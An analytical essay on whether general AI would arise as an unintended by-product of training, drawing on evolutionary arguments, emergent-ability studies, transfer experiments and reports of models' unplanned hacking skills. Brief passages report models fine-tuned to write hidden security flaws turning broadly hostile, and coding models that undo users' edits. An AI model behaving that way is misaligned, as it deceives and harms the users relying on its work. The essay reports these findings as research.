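Robin Hanson, who sees intelligence as a collection of many tools, thinks the final step was small. He told AI Impacts that humans stood out because they could accumulate innovations through culture, and that a person who grew up without culture wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee. Culture depends on watching someone up close and copying them, which takes good observation, the ability to map another body's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands. Speech takes finer control of the mouth. Chimpanzees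 fall a little short in these abilities, and humans passed a threshold. Hanson also said that human and chimpanzee brains look much the same in fine detail. He was reporting his reading of the research, not a study of his own.

If he is right, the last ten percent of the brain's evolution was not hard. Someone observing apes six million years ago would have seen clever animals making no clear progress, and might well have judged general intelligence to be very far off when it was a few modest adjustments away. The last-ten-percent argument warns against the opposite mistake of thinking general intelligence is close when it is still far off.

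Other evidence suggests that the step to human-level intelligence was hard. Hanson conceded that teaching culture to chimpanzees has proved hard, despite some remarkable successes, so they do seem to lack something. No other species has reached the human level either. Shulman and Bostrom don't think the absence of other such species counts for much, because humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and drove all the other hominids extinct. If the first species to reach that level usually shuts out the rest, it will usually be alone even when the step is easy.

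Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which can support life for roughly 5.5 billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing makes it unlikely that intelligence evolves easily. There is no reason to expect the time evolution typically needs to match how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early. It is therefore probably much longer, and we live on one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

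Carter and Hanson both worked out what this would imply about hard steps, meaning steps that would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson compared them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. One lock would normally take an hour and another a million years, but if we hear only about the successful attempts, both took a similar fraction of an hour. We therefore can't infer how hard a hard step was from how long it took, but these times can help us estimate how many hard steps there were, because they should be scattered across the whole available time.

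Suppose evolution took seven hard steps in four billion years, and the last one completed human intelligence. The chance that any of the other six fell within the last six million years, roughly the time since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, is about 6 × 6 million / 4 billion, or 0.9%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contained at most one hard step. That rules out a long series of improbable improvements to the ape brain, but a single step could still have been extremely difficult.

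A hard step should take hundreds of millions of years, even on the lucky planets where it happens. Whether six million years is suspiciously quick depends on when the step became possible. If only apes could have taken it, they took it quickly, which suggests that it was easy. If the ancestors of elephants and crows could have taken it too, the wait was far longer and the step may have been hard.

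The last ten percent may also have come from culture rather than from changes in the brain. By Klotz's dates, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but symbolic thought and complex toolmaking appear in the archaeological record only around 77,000 years ago. If culture made people so capable, thousands of generations did much of the work after the brain had nearly finished evolving. A machine that learns from human writing wouldn't have to repeat that work.

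### What the search cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used. She wanted a high-end figure for what it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a very small worm, performing about 10⁴ operations a second. Together, the animals would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared.

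DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had the largest training run of 2019, at about 10²³ operations. Evolution took a billion billion times as many.

The estimate is very rough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the objections to it. Cotra counted the computation in brains but not in their environment, and two critics who included a simulation of the whole Earth arrived at 10⁴⁵ and 10⁶⁰ operations. Another correction, for the possibility that we exist only because of unusual luck, adds as many as six orders of magnitude. It could add more in the worked example. If every planet takes 10⁴¹ operations, whether or not it succeeds, the expected number of operations for one success is 10⁴² on the easy hypothesis and 10⁵¹ on the hard one.

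Nobody will stumble on general AI if finding it takes as much computation as evolution used. Human evolution shows that a search with no aim can succeed with astronomical resources, but the argument that general AI could arise as a by-product requires a search with far less computation to succeed too. Cotra had a reason to think that training needs less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar's training used less computation than all animal brains together perform in one second, so if training were as wasteful as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. She estimated only about a 10% chance that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than evolution used.

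### How training differs from natural selection

Some of evolution's waste came from having no aim. Much of its selection was for things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom note that an engineer who wanted intelligence could avoid this waste and set a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests. They could not say whether such improvements would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. This is the best support that evolution offers for the deliberate-effort view, since even if a search can find general intelligence without aiming for it, it may need that aim to succeed with a practical amount of computation.

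Anyone who trains a neural network, even a firm that only wants a better translation program, has other advantages over evolution. Natural selection tries random changes, and whether an organism reproduces is a noisy sign of whether its changes were good. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error, and then changes them all together. A network also doesn't have to survive a long childhood or find food for a large brain, burdens that often outweighed the benefits of intelligence for animals.

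Training may be less likely than evolution to produce generality because it is less limited by storage. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. Selection therefore had to produce compact instructions for building a brain that learns. Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, and a large network has room to store many separate solutions. In the toy model of tasks and costs, scarce capacity makes a general mechanism worthwhile, so evolution may have favored one more strongly than training does.

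Evolution and language model training also draw on different material. Natural selection worked in a physical world of rivals and predators, with no example of general intelligence to copy. A language model learns from text written by people, who already have general intelligence. It can pick up a method of reasoning that people took centuries to develop, which makes general ability easier to reach than it was for evolution. But it can also copy the results of that reasoning without learning the method.

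## Experiments on what models learn beyond their training task

Researchers can look for by-products directly, by training a network on one task and then testing it for other abilities.

### Early by-products of prediction

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They report in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that one of the network's 4,096 internal units came to track whether a review was favourable. That unit alone was enough to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.88%.

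The training objective did not include sentiment. The unit probably formed because someone who complains in one sentence is likely to complain in the next, so tracking sentiment helps to predict the words. Radford and colleagues could also change what the network wrote by fixing the unit's value. A positive value produced praise for hammocks and trousers, and a negative value produced mostly complaints.

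Radford and colleagues had foreseen this by-product. They chose product reviews because they wanted to know whether such a low-level objective could lead a network to learn about sentiment. They were surprised only that a single unit held nearly all of what the network had learned about it.

The network did less well against other methods on text that was less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy was 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a much simpler method based on common phrases. Radford and colleagues thought one reason was that Yelp users write about hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews don't mention. The network also did poorly at judging how close two sentences were in meaning when they described pictures, such as one of a sea turtle hunting for fish.

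OpenAI's later language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, learned to predict text from a much wider range of sources. Users could get them to attempt a task by writing a prompt, an input whose natural continuation was the answer. A prompt might contain an instruction or a few solved examples, and the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, didn't change while it worked. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers once it had 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. At 175 billion it also did much better than guessing on an exam covering 57 subjects, including law and history, while versions with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did not.

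OpenAI expected a larger model to be better in general, so the overall improvement was a foreseen by-product. The model's ability to do many specific tasks was closer to a surprise. Wei and colleagues note that pre-training did not explicitly include these tasks, and that people probably don't know all the tasks such models can do.

In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained a 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, without that change, and it beat chance. An ability that GPT-3's developers thought might need a redesign came with more training of the same kind.

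Web text contains many worked sums and much discussion of what words mean, so GPT-3 had at least been trained on similar material. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would represent something its training data never showed. They trained it to predict the next move in games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and it largely succeeded. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

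The experimenters foresaw this by-product in the sense that they were looking for a board. It was also narrow, since the network had learned about Othello from games of Othello. How clearly a probe finds the board depends on how the board is described. As Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they described the board by disc colour and relative to the player whose turn it was.

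### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Typically, performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises sharply. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) points out that Wei and colleagues use the word for sharp, unpredictable jumps, not for abilities that developers didn't intend to create. An unintended ability can still improve slowly for years. A team has less warning if abilities jump, so suddenness affects whether general AI could come as a surprise.

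Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. The table uses invented figures to show how this probability changes as *p* improves in nearly equal steps.

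| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from row to row, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero for the first three rows and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the model in the second row has about a 55% chance of getting none right, so it will often appear to lack the ability.

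The same account of scoring shows how the last stretch of progress can require a much larger model and still bring a sudden gain. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the model's error, measured as −ln *p*, falls as a power of its size. Suppose that quadrupling the size halves the error (another invented figure). Raising accuracy per digit from 50% to 90% then requires a model about 43 times as large, and raising it from 90% to 99% requires a further 110-fold increase, approximately. More than half of the improvement in whole answers comes in that final step. A developer who tracked only whole answers would see little improvement during most of the early growth, and might conclude that the method was failing.

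Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit or none on a multiple-choice question. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks, where nobody had reported such jumps.

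Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that the models' prediction error on six BIG-Bench tasks fell even at sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they thought harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where a model could not lose credit for one wrong digit in a long answer.

Later experiments have found jumps in performance even when scoring is not all-or-nothing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training, using continuous scores, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps. Performance still rose sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

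*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offered a new explanation for sudden jumps in ability as models grow, based on chance differences between training runs. Most studies train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add, hundreds of times for each size, changing only the random starting point. The networks practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that had not. Larger networks were more likely to succeed, and this likelihood rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network per size would see a jump wherever the result happened to switch from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous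 one.

The same thing happened with a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, scrambled its last layer in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. With a model three times as large, all 80 runs learned the format.

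*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when an ability appears suddenly. It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One test was whether a model could continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the network uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version saved just before the change, that version could do most of the task too. This is good evidence of a real internal change, though for simple skills in models that are tiny by current standards.

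The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Abilities are also hard to forecast with scores that change more gradually. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

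Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smooth curve may give little practical warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure, since a program that is nearly correct may be useless. It adds that researchers may know which smooth measure to watch only after the jump. So a team could well be surprised by a particular ability. It is harder to say whether general ability could also surprise them, because many such changes would have to come close together, and in these experiments they came at scattered times.

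### Training in one subject, testing in others

Developers now usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often concentrates on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If practice in mathematics also improves other skills, training on one subject has effects well beyond it.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 existing models fine-tuned for reasoning and found that many had improved in mathematics but not much elsewhere. To find out why, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other learned through reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was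 right. Both versions trained on the same problems, so any difference between them had to come from the method.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
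| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught mathematics about equally well, but imitation made the model worse at programming, following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, though only slightly for following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that it also changed the model much less than imitation did. In the answer to one word problem, 15 words or word fragments changed rank among the model's likely choices after reinforcement learning, compared with 390 after imitation.

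These gains probably overstate how much the model learned about other subjects from mathematics. It hadn't yet received the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and its initial planning score of 10.7 may have been low partly because it didn't give answers in the form the test required. If so, learning to finish a problem with a clear answer would help on almost any test. The small number of altered words also fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to use skills it already had.

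*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tried to rule out the effect of answer formats. It trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements and tested them on four standard sets of mathematics problems. The models also improved on those problems, and they did so during reinforcement learning rather than the imitation training before it. This is firmer evidence of transfer, but only from one part of mathematics to another.

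Transfer between subjects is uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four domains and tested them in the other three. It measured a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of the raw score, and this minimum rose in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test domains. Training on mathematics raised it in every other domain, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. The result was worst for models trained on SQL, a language for querying databases, and tested on mathematics.

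Developers can use such differences to choose what to train on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model may learn quickly in a domain that does little for its other skills, and proposes a training schedule that estimates how much each domain helps the others and selects domains on that basis. A team that uses this method still trains on separate narrow tasks, but it chooses them for their effect on other skills. If this eventually produced general ability, it would be a clear case of a foreseen by-product. A company that only wanted a better mathematics tutor might get some of the same transfer without expecting it.

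Nobody has shown that this kind of transfer extends to every sort of work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning train and test on problems whose answers a computer can check. Gains in programming and science are weak evidence of how well a model would write a biography or settle a dispute between neighbours.

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This is the clearest example here of a surprise, although the models picked up a general pattern of behaviour rather than an ability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions.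 They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that the change depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

### Models that learned only the task

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward depended only on whether it won, drew or lost. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Each network's inputs and outputs described the board and moves of one game, so the chess network could not take in a Go position. AlphaZero was a general method that produced narrow systems. It illustrates none of the four kinds of accident, because each network gained the skill its developers wanted and no ability outside its game.

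The networks in AlphaZero had no way to show an ability outside their training task, if they had one. Vafa and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data. The simulated planets all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law ought to be easy to train to predict forces.

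Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found a different formula each time, and all five were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law.

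Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with Othello. They gave networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position of the discs, and measured whether each network gave the same answer for different lists of moves that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and an untrained network of the same design scored 0.708. When they had another network reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a position with exactly the right set of legal moves, so it had learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

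This does not refute Li and colleagues. A network can contain information about the board that a probe can read, yet make little use of it when learning something new. Such information is a by-product of training in a weak sense. General AI would also have to apply what it learned on one task to unfamiliar ones.

### Why the orbit model missed the law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found several reasons for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never learned their arrangement well enough to calculate distances reliably. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

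These networks predicted orbits well without learning Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, a network computed the shape of the planet's ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. A probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the probe instead recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

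The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits better, because a long record of past positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Someone who wanted only accurate orbits would have chosen it and never obtained the force law. To get the law, Liu and colleagues had to give up some accuracy on the training task, and they chose a history of two positions because they already knew that two are enough for Newton's equations. This supports the deliberate-effort view only slightly, because they didn't put the law itself into the network, and someone could choose such a simple restriction for an unrelated reason, such as saving memory.

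Both kinds of test are open to doubt. A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning a network to test it may damage what it had learned, a danger stated in the subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". If that happened in the orbit experiment, the original network may have learned more physics than Vafa and colleagues could detect.

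### What separates the successes from the failures

The breadth of a model's training data explains a good deal of what it learns beyond its training task. GPT-3 learned from text about many subjects. The sentiment network was trained only on product reviews, and it did well on film reviews but poorly on sentences that described pictures. AlphaZero's networks were each trained on one game. In the toy model, broader data corresponds to a larger number of tasks, and a general mechanism is worthwhile only when that number is large.

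Breadth also helps to explain why reinforcement learning had such different results for AlphaZero and Qwen. Both received rewards for success in a narrow field. But AlphaZero's networks started with random weights, whereas Qwen had already learned from a broad collection of text, so it had skills in programming and science that training in mathematics could strengthen. The experiments on transfer therefore show that narrow training can improve a system that is already broad, but not that it can make a system broad in the first place.

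*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that a model's error in predicting text corresponds closely to what it can do, across different sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. This qualifies the argument that better prediction must bring understanding, because the abilities that come with a given reduction in error depend on the text the model is predicting.

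A large amount of data is not enough to make a model learn an underlying law. The orbit network trained on 10 million solar systems, but the task was the same for all of them, and fitting a curve was enough to do it. The argument from breadth predicts that if the training had also included falling apples, tides and collisions between moons, the network would have been more likely to learn a single law than a separate trick for each. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

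The training method matters too. Huan and colleagues trained on the same mathematics problems with two methods and got broad gains with one and losses with the other. Chance also matters in borderline cases, as with the addition networks that differed only in their random starting points. Researchers also set different standards. GPT-3 passed by doing a kind of task that people often write about, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked their network to apply a concept that had never appeared in its training data. Some of the contrast between the positive and negative results would probably disappear if everyone used the harder test.

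### From particular abilities to general intelligence

All these experiments measure particular abilities. Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence because even a long list of abilities is not the same as the ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared for. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports a related distinction by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They accept that language models have emergent capabilities but deny that the models have shown "emergent intelligence", which would mean solving problems by using their existing capabilities ever faster and with fewer resources. Finding more skills would not settle whether models have it. An experiment would have to measure how much help a system needs with each new kind of problem, and whether it needs less as it goes on.

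The negative results also have limits. The orbit network was less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, and results on Word in Context show that a larger model may succeed where a smaller one failed. The orbit network was also trained only on positions, so its failure to discover gravity does not show what a model could do after reading physics textbooks.

Experiments are also a poor way to find abilities that arise by accident. Somebody has to think of an ability before testing for it, so the published results favour by-products that researchers partly expected. Experiments are least suited to the case where nobody wants or expects general ability, because no one would be running the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends releasing a model and watching what people do with it as one of the best ways to discover new abilities.

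## What AI developers aimed at and what they got

The organisations behind today's most general AI systems said early on that they were pursuing general ability. DeepMind, founded in 2010, said its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", and the organisation pledged in its 2018 charter to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". So people who sought generality did make the most general systems, but it is harder to tell whether they succeeded because they sought it.

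### Seventy-two projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from a wider search, which also found 70 projects for 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped. The other 15 projects in the 2020 survey were new.

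Fitzgerald and colleagues worked from public information, mainly in English, such as papers, websites, news articles and databases of companies and code. They counted a project if it called its work AGI, or if it was trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. A project counted as active if it had made at least one public update in three years. They say that the results depend on their interpretation and that they may have missed projects, so 72 is a minimum. A project can also easily claim to aim at AGI, and the researchers kept a separate list of projects that claimed to focus on it but showed little other sign of working on it.

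The list of AGI projects left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many others to survey. That makes sense for such a list, but it selects these groups by their intentions, so the list can't show whether intention is necessary. It would have left out a group that was about to build general AI by accident while improving a translation program.

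The list does show that aiming for general AI isn't enough to produce it. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne called Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Neither brain project produced a general AI system, although both were also doing neuroscience. DeepMind spent years producing narrow systems such as AlphaZero. Developers with the same aim got board-game programs when they trained systems on games and broad language models when they trained them on text.

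People with narrower aims also deserve some of the credit. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and demonstrated it mainly as a better way to translate. Several of them worked at Google Brain, which is not among the 72 projects.

### Why a pure accident would be hard to observe

Nearly every company that can afford to train the largest models now says that it wants general AI, so these companies' record is poor evidence about whether intention matters. Suppose that companies with this aim do 95% of the training that is large enough to produce general AI (an invented figure). The probability that the first general system comes from one of them is then 95% if intention makes no difference and 100% if it is necessary. Seeing general AI come from such a company would therefore multiply the odds that intention is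 necessary by only 100/95, or about 1.05, compared with 2 if these companies did half the training.

If a company that wanted only a better translator built a general AI system, that would refute the claim that general AI requires deliberate effort. But few companies working at the largest scale still have such narrow aims, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence for the claim.

Developers can also adopt an aim after they get results. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, almost a year after Meta had released its first Llama language model. Meta's aim in 2024 therefore doesn't show that its language models came from a search for general AI.

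The intention to build general AI probably mattered because it attracted funding. Few investors would have paid for GPT-3 if they had wanted only a program that completes sentences, and people who expected general ability had a reason to keep making models larger. This is consistent with the argument about variety in training, since somebody has to pay for the training.

### Abilities that developers say they did not train for

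The best-documented recent case is in computer security. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 standard analysis tools but no specific instructions or specialised knowledge. The model found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in open-source software.

Two months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported a much bigger jump with a newer Anthropic model. They say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in a program. Among other things, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system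 known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce exploits overnight and had working ones in the morning.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes in the two mildest of five grades | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, the most severe grade | 0 | 10 |

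The Firefox row comes from one experiment, in which Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts. The other rows come from runs on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while working exploits went from almost none to 181, so anyone who counted only working exploits would have had almost no warning. This is much like the pattern with ten-digit sums, because an exploit is useful only if every step works, and one of Mythos Preview's exploits chained together four vulnerabilities. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

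The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself and also found it a step up from earlier models, though models' security skills were already improving rapidly. Outsiders can confirm the ability by testing the model, but they have to rely on Anthropic to know what went into the training.

Anthropic's earlier post *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives a reason to read the claim narrowly. It calls Claude's security skills "byproducts" of developing generally useful assistants, but also reports that a small research team had worked on improving them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, at many security tasks. The team concentrated on finding and fixing vulnerabilities and deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic used the same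 methods on Mythos Preview, the model's skill at finding flaws may come partly from that work. Its skill at exploiting them, which improved most, is more likely to be a by-product.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first coding model that OpenAI trained directly to identify vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. The security skills of OpenAI's earlier models were therefore also largely a by-product. OpenAI expected those skills to grow, and when it released the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, it was already planning as though each new model could reach what it classes as "High" ability in cybersecurity.

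Direct training seems to have added less than one might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking challenges and scored 90% on attacking web applications, compared with the older model's 87%. GPT-5.3-Codex was still the first model to pass all of OpenAI's thresholds for "High". The card doesn't isolate the effect of the direct training, and the older model's 87% left little room for improvement.

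Hacking is also closely related to programming, which these companies train for heavily. Someone who can repair a program knows much of what is needed to break it. These cases are therefore good evidence only that skills transfer between closely related tasks.

### What developers build on purpose

Developers also build training environments to fix particular weaknesses. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as undoing somebody's work, when a user had edited the same files. So when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex by reinforcement learning, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then wrote a new test to check whether this had worked.

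A human colleague would hardly need to be taught this. Broad training on text and code had evidently not made the models reliable at it. OpenAI noticed the problem and fixed it by building something specific. Developers do the same for office work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its systems to build financial models.

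This work may be a sign that general ability isn't coming by itself, since developers have to patch the gaps one at a time. But in the toy model of tasks and costs, each new environment also adds to the variety of tasks, which makes a general mechanism more worthwhile. If tasks for which nobody built an environment improve too, the environments are doing more than filling gaps. Exploitation is one such task, if Anthropic's account is right.

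OpenAI's most ambitious target is an automated AI researcher. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that OpenAI's chief executive had announced the goal of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full researcher by 2028. The Information called such a system a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

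On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The full researcher is due by March 2028. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But in the previous six months, over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

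As with Clune's programme, general AI produced by this plan would not be an accident, even if its makers could not explain how it worked.

### A test of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how broad training and deliberate engineering can combine. It is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so a player who finishes after many wasted actions scores lower than one who learns quickly.

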